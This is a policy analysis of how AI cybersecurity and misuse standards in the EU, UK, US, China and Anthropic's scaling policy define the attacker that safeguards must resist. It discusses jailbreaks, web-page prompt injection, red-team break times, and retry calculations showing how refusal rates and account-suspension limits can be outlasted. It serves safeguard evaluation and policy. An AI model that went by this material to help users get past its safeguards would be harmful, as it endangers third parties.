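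CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* standard could eventually have more legal effect than EN 304 223. Its catalogue entry links it to the AI Act, though as "Not Harmonized", and gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. If the EU later cites the standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it would be presumed to meet the cybersecurity duties in Article 15. They couldn't use it to show that a chatbot's misuse safeguards satisfy Article 55.

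The first edition of prEN 18282 may not include changes requested in public comments, such as a stronger or more clearly defined attacker. The German version of the draft, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), was open for comment until 15 July 2026. A final vote would normally follow, but a temporary measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows AI Act standards to skip it if the result of the comment stage is positive. If prEN 18282 takes this route, its drafters would deal with the comments, including valid ones, in the next version.

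### ISO/IEC 27090 and NIST's projects

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing a document on threats to AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090. It is guidance, so it imposes no obligations. In May 2026 CEN-CENELEC still cited it as a draft and borrowed some of its definitions. Data poisoning, for instance, is an attack in which "the attacker manipulates data" used for training. In model theft, someone copies enough of a model, either directly or by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. These definitions describe what the attacker does but not the attacker's skill or resources.

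NIST's control overlays take a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies already use and adapt it to settings such as an AI assistant or a group of AI agents. NIST outlined them in a concept paper in August 2025. Its cyber profile for AI, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Neither project binds private developers, and both leave an organisation to identify the threats it faces.

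One part of the cyber profile advises organisations on defending themselves against attackers who use AI. A hospital could use it to prepare for phishing emails written by a chatbot, but the company that runs the chatbot would learn little from it about how determined a phisher its safeguards should be able to stop.

### The user as customer and as attacker

These standards protect an organisation and its users from third parties, but in misuse the user is the attacker. Their lists of attacks also omit some jailbreaks, but that is easier to fix, and later editions will probably add more.

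An outsider could plant text on a web page that a pharmacy chain's chatbot reads, causing it to tell customers the wrong doses. The chain and its customers would both want this to stop, and cybersecurity standards suit this situation well. A customer with a valid account could also jailbreak the chatbot and get help making a toxic gas. The chatbot would leak no data and stay online, and other customers would notice nothing, but the gas would endanger strangers who may never have heard of the pharmacy.

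The definitions in these standards fit an outside attacker much better than an attacker who is a customer. CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 defines cybersecurity for AI as resilience against "malicious third parties exploiting the system's vulnerabilities". It defines cybersecurity risk as potential loss or disruption from an incident affecting the AI system, and a note describes the harm as falling on "an organization". The introduction mentions harm to safety and health, but an assessor who applied the definition of risk literally could record the toxic gas case as harmless to the system.

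The British Code has a category for end-users, which the UK government says it created because others are expected to "help inform and protect" them. Strangers harmed by a customer's jailbreak might count as "affected entities", a category that includes people who never use the system. Under provision 10.3, developers and operators should support them during and after a cyber security incident. This offers the victims some help if someone classifies the jailbreak as an incident, but it does not prevent the customer from jailbreaking the system.

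Applying these provisions to misuse can backfire. Under provision 3.2, developers tell system operators about threats that the developers can't resolve, and operators pass this on to end-users, ideally with detailed descriptions of the risks. This helps end-users be careful about a threat like a poisoned web page, but with a jailbreak, the operator would be describing it to people who might use it.

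The rule on cost and risk tolerance also works differently for misuse. A company that suffers a data breach pays for much of the damage through lost business and repairs, so its own risk tolerance is a reasonable, if imperfect, guide to how much it should spend on security. When a user gets help with a weapon, most of the damage falls on others. The company could plan for a weak attacker and choose cheap safeguards, consistent with its own risk tolerance, without giving the people at risk any say.

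Cybersecurity standards can still help against misuse. A filter that catches an outsider's hidden instructions may also catch a user's jailbreak, and access controls can keep out some dangerous people. Sotiropoulos calls misuse "out of scope" for his guide but lists seven measures in it that could help, including rate limits, logging and monitoring for prohibited uses. An organisation still has to decide how strong to make these measures. A rate limit set to stop someone copying the model may be far too high to hinder someone who needs only thirty answers.

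### Clauses that do reach users

A few provisions in the British Code treat users as a possible danger, and ETSI kept all of them in EN 304 223:

- Prohibited uses (4.5): developers and operators should make end-users aware of what they may not do. This may deter a careless user but won't stop a determined one.
- Attacks through the programming interface (6.2): a developer that offers outside customers access through such an interface shall apply controls against attacks that come through it. The attacker here could be a paying customer, but the examples concern copying or poisoning the model.
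- Reverse engineering (9.4): developers should check that end-users can't use the model's outputs to work out its non-public features or training data. The user is the attacker, but the developer is the main victim.
- Unintended influence (9.4.1): developers should evaluate outputs to ensure they don't give end-users "unintended influence over the system". A jailbreak arguably does exactly that.
- Logging (12.1): operators shall log user actions. The logs could help to identify and ban a misuser, though the stated purposes are security compliance, investigating incidents and fixing vulnerabilities.

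Provision 9.4.1 comes closest to a duty to resist misuse, but it is a recommendation, and "influence over the system" poorly describes a user who wants harmful instructions. Provisions 6.2 and 12.1 are worded more strongly. None of the five provisions describes the user's skill, persistence or budget.

Some of the guide's examples go further than the Code. Sotiropoulos advises a small organisation releasing an open-access model to add safeguards against misuse, such as phishing or misinformation campaigns. In one example, the organisation has built a model for legal advice, and he suggests safety measures that disable other uses. These measures could work reasonably well against someone with an ordinary account but much less well against someone who has downloaded the weights, and the guide doesn't distinguish between the two.

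The European draft defines direct prompt injection as an attacker giving an AI system crafted instructions to influence its behaviour "contrary to its intended use", which covers a user who types in a jailbreak. As with misuse enablement in the NIST taxonomy, whether something counts as an attack depends on what the provider intended. CEN-CENELEC also want providers to take "foreseeable misuse" into account when they protect a system against unauthorised third parties.

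The wording of Article 15 is less clear on whether a jailbreaker is an "unauthorised" third party. A private individual who uses a company's chatbot is neither its provider nor its deployer, so they could count as a third party. A provider could argue that a customer with an account is authorised to use the system, and a regulator could reply that nobody authorised them to get round the safeguards. I think the regulator has the better argument, since a jailbreak plainly alters the system's outputs. Even if the regulator won, Article 15 would cover the jailbreaker only where the system is high-risk, which a general chatbot usually isn't, and the provider would still choose how capable a jailbreaker to plan for.

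| Document | Legal force | Who is protected | How the attacker is described |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Code (2025) | Voluntary | Organisations and end-users | Attack types; own threat modelling |
| TS 104 223 and EN 304 223 (2025) | Voluntary; no link to an EU law | Organisations and end-users | Same as the UK Code |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Statute, for high-risk systems | High-risk systems and people they affect | "Unauthorised third parties"; attack types |
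| prEN 18282 (2026) | Draft; could give a presumption of conformity with Article 15 | Mainly the AI system and its operator | Malicious or unauthorised third parties; attack types; a clause on attacker knowledge |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance; still a draft in May 2026 | Organisations with AI systems | Attack types |
| NIST control overlays | Voluntary for private developers; concept paper in 2025 | Organisations that use or build AI | Own risk assessment |
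| NIST cyber profile for AI | Voluntary; preliminary draft in December 2025 | Organisations, including targets of AI-assisted attacks | Own risk assessment; includes attackers who use AI |

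## What US state laws and Chinese rules require

The California and New York laws and the Chinese rules don't specify how skilled, patient or well funded an attacker the safeguards must resist. The two state laws require large developers of the most capable AI models to publish and follow a safety framework that sets out the risks they measure and the safeguards they apply. Chinese providers test their chatbots with banks of questions when they register a service, and the rules set pass marks as percentages.

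### The harms in the two state laws

California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York's equivalent, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the codified text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The definition of catastrophic risk is the same in the RAISE Act and in the copy of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI laws. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage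 to property. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The item on weapons uses "expert-level" to describe the assistance and doesn't specify who receives it. A novice and a trained biologist could both get expert-level help, and the laws don't require a developer to plan for both.

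The item on cyberattacks excludes an important kind of misuser, the person who directs the attack. A criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot, has it write ransomware and directs every step of the attack is providing human oversight, so the attack probably falls outside the definition however much damage it does. It would probably be covered if the criminal instead gave a jailbroken AI agent a target and left it to work unsupervised. A developer could therefore leave criminals who direct their own attacks out of its framework.

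Both laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. As with NIST's marginal risk, how this applies depends largely on the user's expertise. An expert might piece a procedure together from a dozen published papers, while a novice would need the model's summary. The laws don't specify whether that summary is "substantially similar" to the papers.

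### A duty to follow one's own framework

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects. Four of them matter most for misuse safeguards:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities;
- the mitigations it applies once it has assessed the model;
- how it reviews whether those mitigations are adequate before it releases the model;
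- how it uses third parties to assess the risk and the effectiveness of the mitigations.

California requires developers to describe how they "approach" these subjects, and New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same subjects. Neither law sets a minimum level of protection for the mitigations.

A company would break its framework if it promised to test its safeguards against a trained biologist with six months and $100,000, and not to release a model that failed, but then released one after only an afternoon of testing with amateurs. New York's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for each later violation. If the framework had promised only mitigations suited to the risk, a company that did the same testing and released its model would have a good argument that it complied.

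This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. New York's attorney general could argue that the second framework isn't detailed enough, since the Act also penalizes failure to publish a compliant document. But the Act doesn't list a description of the attacker among the required details.

The first company could also change the attacker it describes from the biologist to a novice. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so the public would normally learn of it. But developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and some might use this to keep their description of the attacker private. They must explain any redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

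Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The second company would risk violating this rule by claiming, after its afternoon of testing, that its safeguards could withstand determined experts, but it could avoid the problem by not making the claim. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, but it need not state which attacker it assumed.

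California chose this approach after its governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have regulated frontier models more extensively. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch", relying on transparency to ensure safety.

### Thieves have a clause of their own

The clause on model weights comes closest to identifying an attacker. It requires the framework to cover how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". It doesn't specify the attacker's skill, time or money, whereas the EU Code describes ten professionals with up to EUR 1 million. The developer must describe its security practices, but the clause sets no standard for them.

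No equivalent clause covers misuse. California's legislature mentions "malicious uses" in its findings, which explain why it passed the law, but the duties refer only to mitigations for catastrophic risks and don't mention jailbreaks or hostile users.

The incident reporting rules also do little to expose weak safeguards. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But if a tester finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons and nobody has yet been harmed, the developer has nothing to report. Even the theft of model weights counts as an incident only once it has led to death or injury.

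California's Department of Technology will recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, but the law doesn't require it to consider attackers. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the Act and consider further publication requirements. The office could plausibly require developers to publish what attacker they assumed. Setting a minimum attacker that safeguards must resist would be harder, because the Act doesn't require developers to reach any level of protection.

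### The "sophisticated actors" New York removed

An earlier version of New York's law, Senate bill S. 6953-A, came closer to specifying an attacker. It would have required developers to describe protections that reduced the risk of unauthorized access to their models, or misuse of them, "including by sophisticated actors". The law that takes effect in 2027 omits that phrase.

According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version of the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. On 27 March 2026 she signed a substantially different law that closely follows California's. The table compares the earlier print with the law signed in March.

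| | S. 6953-A | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Attackers mentioned | "Sophisticated actors", for unauthorized access and misuse | "Internal or external parties", for unreleased weights |
| Duty on safeguards | Appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk | Compliance with the developer's own framework |
| Ban on release | If it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
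| Test records | Enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests | Published summaries |
| Independent audit | Every year | None; the framework covers the use of third parties |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The bill didn't define "sophisticated", which could have meant a skilled jailbreaker or an intelligence service. Still, a developer that planned only for amateurs would have had trouble justifying its protections.

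The duty to have appropriate safeguards and the ban on risky releases probably mattered more than the phrase. They would have let the attorney general argue that a release was unreasonable because a likely attacker could get past the safeguards, whatever the developer's policy said. The test records would have helped, since anyone repeating a test needs to know roughly how skilled the testers were and how long they had. The amended law also covers smaller disasters, but it doesn't specify who might cause them.

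### China's question banks

Chinese rules are much more specific about testing. In February 2024, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its full text is in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China.

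Both documents list 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 include copyright infringement, defamation and inaccurate medical information. The provider builds question banks covering these risks, updates the banks at least monthly, and draws random samples from them for three tests.

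| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of outputs contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions on at least 17 risks | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

A model tested on the smallest permitted samples may produce up to 100 unsafe outputs, answer up to 15 questions it should refuse, and refuse up to 15 it should answer. The limit on unnecessary refusals is good because without it, a model that refused everything would pass the refusal test. The questions the model should answer cover subjects such as gender, health, and China's political system, history and culture.

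TC260-003 requires all three pass marks. The 2025 national standard keeps only the 90% mark in its main text and moves the refusal rates and the sizes of the banks and samples to an appendix "for Reference". An official may still expect a provider to meet the figures in the appendix, but the provider now has a better argument for using another method.

None of the 31 risks specifically mentions cyberattacks or biological weapons, though questions about weapons might fit under terrorism, national security or other content prohibited by law. A sentence in TC260-003 tells providers to focus on the possibility that someone could use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but TC260-003 includes no test for this, and the 2025 standard omits the sentence.

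Even then, a model with a serious weakness could pass. The refusal bank needs only 20 questions on each of the 17 main risks. If a provider puts 20 weapons questions in a bank of 500, a random sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. With 12 in the sample, a model that answered every weapons question and refused everything else would score 96%. Samples vary, but such a model would pass about 19 times out of 20.

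### How a recommended standard gains force

A vendor's catalogue entry for the standard, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), lists it as a "National Standard (Recommended)". It gains most of its practical force from the registration process, which works roughly as follows:

1. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven Chinese government bodies issued in July 2023, provide for a security assessment in Article 17. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains that TC260-003 sets a clear standard for that assessment.
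2. The provider checks its service against each provision of TC260-003 and records whether it conforms. It can do this itself or hire an outside assessor.
3. It submits a report when it files the service with the authorities. If it did the assessment itself, the people responsible for the company, the assessment and its legality must sign the report.
4. The authorities can use TC260-003 as a reference when they judge whether the service is safe.

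The national standard is also meant to support filing and registration, mainly for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Under TC260-003, a provider that missed a pass mark wouldn't necessarily fail, because it could prove that another measure achieves the same effect or explain how it plans to meet the requirement later. But a company that wants to launch a chatbot has a strong reason to follow a method that officials already know.

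TC260-003 also tells providers that build on another company's foundation model to use one that has been through filing, so a developer that skipped the process would lose potential business customers. But in a note to its translation of the 2025 standard, CSET says it is unclear whether the more stringent measures can be enforced, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

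### What a 95% refusal rate means for someone who retries

The refusal test measures how a model responds when someone asks each question once, but a real user can try again. Suppose every attempt has a 5% chance of getting an answer, independently of all the others. The chance of at least one answer in n attempts is:

P(n) = 1 − 0.95^n

This gives the user a 5% chance with one attempt, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. The chance passes 50% by the 14th attempt and reaches 90% by the 45th.

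It is unrealistic to assume that repeated attempts are independent, because a 95% refusal rate is an average over questions that the model may refuse at different rates. For example, a model that answers a tenth of prohibited questions half the time and always refuses the rest has an average refusal rate of 95%. A user who repeats one randomly chosen question then has at most a 10% chance of getting an answer, however many times they ask.

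Someone who rewords the request after each refusal may do much better. The last column of the table assumes that such a user's chance of success starts at 5% and rises with every attempt by one percentage point, which is an invented rate.

| Attempts | Independent attempts | Repeats one question | Learns from refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 63% |
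| 20 | 64% | 10% | 96% |

The same test score can therefore correspond to a 10% or a 96% chance of success after twenty attempts. The formula gives an upper limit on that chance for a user who only repeats a question, because any variation between questions makes retrying less useful. It can greatly underestimate the chance for a user who learns, especially once they find a universal jailbreak.

Account suspensions can limit retries. Under TC260-003, a provider should take measures such as suspending service when a user enters prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day. A user could stay under both limits by making four attempts a day with harmless questions in between. If the attempts are independent, this user would need 12 days to reach a 90% chance of getting an answer.

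The delay is much longer for an attacker who needs many answers. The novice in the example from Clymer and colleagues needs 30 answers, which would take 600 attempts at an average of 20 per answer, or 150 days at four attempts a day. The suspension rule delays this attacker more than the refusal rate alone would. But the attacker could open more accounts, and the rule counts only the inputs that the provider's filters detect, so a well-disguised request might not count.

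The 2025 standard no longer sets the number of attempts at three or five. Providers choose the number and must announce the rule to users, so a misuser may also learn how many attempts they can make without triggering it.

### When a pass mark describes an attacker

A test with a pass mark simulates an attacker who asks each question once, in the wording the provider chose, and gives up after a refusal. A provider could make this attacker stronger by adding known jailbreaks to the question bank at each monthly update. The test would then also simulate someone who copies attacks from a forum, but not someone who adapts them to the model's replies.

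The Chinese documents don't require such questions. They tell providers to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that "obviously" invite prohibited content, and to answer all others. Jailbreaks often work by making a harmful request look harmless, so the refusal rule often doesn't cover them. A harmful answer could still count against the 90% mark for generated content, but only if the question bank contains a question that produces it.

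The provider also writes the test questions, which makes the test easier to pass. The 2025 standard suggests improving the model with a bank of risky questions and then testing it again. A model trained on the questions in its test could score 99% and still answer one of them after a small change in wording. In the safety case from Clymer and colleagues, by contrast, the people who build the safeguards never see the test requests.

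A separate provision of the 2025 standard calls for providers to monitor inputs continuously to prevent injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. It sets no pass mark, and the suggested assessment is to look for monitoring systems, detection methods and logs, so an assessor could approve them without attempting a jailbreak. CSET's translators believe the drafters were concerned mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse, which may explain the standard's emphasis.

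A 95% refusal rate would be much stronger evidence that a model resists misuse if the tester could keep trying after a refusal. A rule could give an experienced jailbreaker one hour on each of 300 harmful questions and require the model to give no useful answer to at least 285 of them. This would specify the attacker's skill and time as well as the passing score. The test would take one person about seven and a half working weeks, which a large developer could afford.

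Scores from such a test would depend partly on the tester, so they would be harder to compare across companies. With a fixed question bank, an official can ask two chatbots the same questions and compare the results directly. This helps check how chatbots respond to ordinary users, but it provides little evidence of how they would respond to an attacker who keeps trying.

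## How developers choose the attacker and how the choice changes the result

No law, code or standard covered so far specifies the skill, time and money of the attacker that a misuse safeguard must resist, so developers decide this themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published its choice at length and revised it several times since 2025. Other developers can choose differently, so Anthropic's choice may not be typical. Its documents show where the choice enters a safeguard assessment, and the tests published with them show how much it changes the results.

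### The attacker behind Anthropic's 2025 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, required these protections once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

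Anthropic's policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the full standard, under which red-teaming had to show that attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help. A footnote leaves open how many hours the red team gets, what access it has and what counts as passing. Anthropic's reason is that the right threshold depends on how well a developer monitors its system and how quickly it fixes problems. This is reasonable, since a jailbreak matters less if the developer blocks it within a day, but it means that the standard depends mostly on how "realistic" is interpreted.

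Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) fills in some of the detail. The company consulted Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a workshop of experts, and then narrowed the attacker down in stages:

1. The attacker has a basic scientific or technical background and wants to build a weapon.
2. Such a project takes weeks or months, and a non-expert needs dozens of answers along the way.
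3. The attacker therefore needs a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities largely intact.
4. The likeliest source is the internet, where the attacker finds a jailbreak that someone else has published.

Each stage is plausible, but the second and third each exclude some attackers. Anthropic gives less assurance against people who need only a little guidance or who take a different route to a weapon. A trained biologist with three unanswered questions probably belongs to the first group. Even a non-expert might get a good plan in one sitting and carry it out without further help, and Anthropic says it isn't confident about how likely this is. It "provisionally excluded" such short interactions from its main analysis, though it thinks its safeguards reduce that risk too. Anthropic also says the ASL-3 deployment measures are not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks or misuse unrelated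 to these weapons. At launch, the filters covered only biological weapons.

In the fourth stage, Anthropic's main attacker is a novice who can use jailbreaks that experts have found. The attacker needs almost no jailbreaking skill, only a search engine and good timing. In the safety case from Clymer and colleagues, whether a novice can use experts' jailbreaks depends partly on the testing rules.

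Anthropic considers other ways to get persistent help, such as inventing or buying a jailbreak, abusing a trusted customer's exemption or stealing the model weights, but judges them all less likely. Anthropic wrote the standard itself, reads it as requiring only "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm, and judged that it had met it. It acknowledges that others could read the standard more strictly, for example as a duty to guard against every path, but rejects that reading because the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits.

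For weight theft, the policy covers hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. It excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, as well as state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. The stated reason for the exclusions is that testing should confirm the model wouldn't much increase the excluded attackers' ability to do harm.

Anthropic changed the list of attackers in the same month that it activated the protections. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, a revision of 14 May 2025 excluded all "sophisticated insiders", whereas the earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The standard defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, so the protections no longer had to resist theft by an employee with that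 access. Anthropic called the revision minor and said it would continue to strengthen its protections against insiders.

### One day in five

Anthropic expects that a highly effective public jailbreak will be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Whether that is rare enough depends on the attacker's patience. The novice imagined by Clymer and colleagues needs 30 answers and can use three a day. Applying Anthropic's estimate to that novice gives the following:

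| Length of project | Days with a working jailbreak | Answers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.4 to 2.8 | 4 to 8 |
| 60 days | 6 to 12 | 18 to 36 |

The two-week novice gets far fewer than 30 answers. A novice who keeps going for two months might get all 30, if jailbreaks are available as often as one day in five. The calculation assumes that the novice hears of each jailbreak immediately, which is generous to the novice, and that the jailbroken model is as helpful as an unprotected one, which Anthropic's tests suggest is often untrue. Anthropic also presents its figure as an upper estimate. Still, its own attacker has "weeks if not months", and the safeguard looks much better at the short end of that range.

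### What the later policy changed

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, so it doesn't commit to following its industry recommendations if other developers don't.

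The table compares the 2025 attacker with those at three capability levels in the current policy. "Unstated" means the published standard or policy gives no value.

| | ASL-3 safeguards (2025) | Known chemical or biological weapons (2026) | Novel chemical or biological weapons (2026) | Automated research (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Individuals or groups | Individual users and relatively small teams | Well-resourced teams | Any users, including those backed by leading states; insiders |
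| Technical skill | Basic scientific or technical background | Basic technical background | Recent PhDs from top programmes | Up to world-class |
| Jailbreaking skill | Little, in the main scenario | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Access | Generally available products | Products or stolen weights | Products or stolen weights | Products, stolen weights or internal tools |
| Time | Weeks to months | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
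| Money | Unstated | Unstated | Millions of dollars | Unstated |
| Main exclusions | Short interactions; jailbreaks that aren't universal | None stated | For security, groups bound by a credible safety regime | For weight theft, developers bound by such a regime |
| Safeguards succeed if | Highly effective universal jailbreaks are rare and hard to find | Jailbreaking is hard to do "reliably, sustainably" | Even well-staffed groups are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably | Same as for novel weapons, and insiders gain no significant help |
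| Anthropic's own plan | Apply ASL-3 | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more topics | Several projects, including red-teaming that beats its bug bounty |

The success criteria in the three 2026 columns come from the industry recommendations. Only the last row describes what Anthropic plans to do on its own.

For known weapons, Anthropic will keep filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the filters it introduced in 2025. The 2025 standard measured safeguards against an attacker's realistic resources, while the current plan measures them against an older safeguard. Filters of 2025 strength would therefore still fulfil the plan if jailbreakers got twice as good. Anthropic also says it expects to keep meeting its recommendation at this level but can't guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt.

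The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes Anthropic's new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and concludes that it relies mainly on trust. Anthropic describes a similar difficulty in milder terms. It recommends that each developer make a strong argument that its systems are safe, but accepts that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. It would prefer third parties to decide.

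### The team that needs a specialist

The description of the attacker can also affect the outcome before anyone has tested a safeguard. In the level for novel weapons, it helps define when a model counts as dangerous.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. By early 2026 the threshold concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms. Since May 2026 it has referred to a well-resourced team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs. A model reaches the threshold if it lets this team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists.

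A model that halves the time such a team needs for most of its work but can't replace the specialist might have crossed a threshold based on assistance, but it would not cross one based on substitution. In its version history, Anthropic says the update "revises" the threshold to track the threat better, while ConductAtlas reports that the company elsewhere called it a clarification. The new wording is easier to test, because evaluators can ask whether the model does a specified person's job. Whether it also leaves more models below the threshold depends on how Anthropic applied the old wording.

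If a developer assumes a stronger attacker, the model looks less dangerous, because capable people need less help from it, but its safeguards look weaker, because capable people are harder to stop. A developer could therefore get a favourable answer on both by assuming a strong team when judging whether the model crosses the danger threshold and a weak one when testing the safeguards.

Anthropic's policy comes close to this pairing at the level for novel weapons. Anthropic assumes a team with millions of dollars when it sets the threshold, but it plans to extend protections that it first designed for people with basic training. It describes the ASL-3 deployment standard as mainly about actors with "relatively modest resources and expertise". One innocent explanation is that probably only a strong team could develop a novel weapon. The plan's wording, "at least as strong", also allows for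 stronger protections. Anthropic does name the stronger attacker in its industry recommendation, but it does not say that it expects to meet the recommendation at this level, although it does say so at the level for known weapons.

### What testers needed to break the safeguards

By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. If the standard were that no expert should ever succeed, all of these systems would have failed, so nobody could use the result to tell good safeguards from bad ones.

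An expert broke the older system in ten minutes and the newer one in over seven hours. An attacker with five minutes would have broken neither, one with an hour would have broken only the older system, and one with a full working day would probably have broken both. The AI Security Institute says the newer system took about forty times as much effort to break, though both attacks were for biological misuse and worked about equally well.

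Newer models aren't automatically harder to break. The Institute compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that the scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them, and notes that companies also choose which of their systems to protect best. Davies (2025), one of the Institute's researchers, draws the same conclusion in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

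Anthropic ran larger tests with many more people. The table puts them beside the Institute's.

| Test | Attackers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, older system | Expert | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak using a publicly known weakness |
| AI Security Institute, newer system | Expert | Over 7 hours | New universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, invited programme | 405 invited testers | Over 3,000 hours in total | No universal jailbreak with the required detail |
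| Anthropic, public challenge | 339 people who passed the first of eight questions | 33 hours or more, 50 on average, for those who finished | Four people passed all eight |
| Anthropic, automated test | Known jailbreak techniques | 10,000 examples | 99.7% blocked |

The invited programme's 3,000 hours were divided among 405 people, an average of about seven and a half hours each. In the public challenge, nobody finished in less than an estimated 33 hours. Some invited testers presumably worked much longer than the average and others hardly at all, and the two tests used different versions of the filters. Even so, a large total is weak evidence of how well the filters resist one persistent attacker if most of the hours come from people who stopped early.

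The result of the public challenge depended as much on the definition of a break as on the time. At least 339 people got the model to answer one or more of the eight questions, but only four got it to answer all eight. Anthropic defines a break as getting all eight answers because the attacker it assumes needs many answers. For an attacker who needs only one, the relevant figure is 339.

The four successful testers also got less from the model than they would have without the filters. Graders counted the useful details in each answer, and the jailbroken answers' average scores, added up over the eight questions, were about 69% of the unprotected model's. Anthropic describes the unprotected model as consistently much better, though the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher on the second question, 4.8 against 4.4. The company also notes that testers moved on as soon as they passed, so the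 69% may understate what they could have got with more work.

A grader told testers how their answers had scored, an advantage no real attacker would have, and on the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. But the tested filters screened for chemical weapons, while the ones Anthropic deployed screened for biological weapons. The deployed filters were also smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer legitimate requests. Anthropic warns that the deployed filters could be less robust than the results suggest.

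The 99.7% result in the automated test applies to an attacker who tries known techniques and never adapts. Human attackers did better. Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, and its other red-teaming found several methods that extracted relevant information, though usually of much lower quality. Anthropic says it has a remedy for each method.

Anthropic tested its ability to repair the filters in a similar way. It split about 16,000 recorded prompts by date, trained a filter on variations of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is encouraging for repairs that take days, but the people who wrote the later prompts had never faced the repaired filter, so they could not look for attacks it missed, as an attacker who had faced it would.

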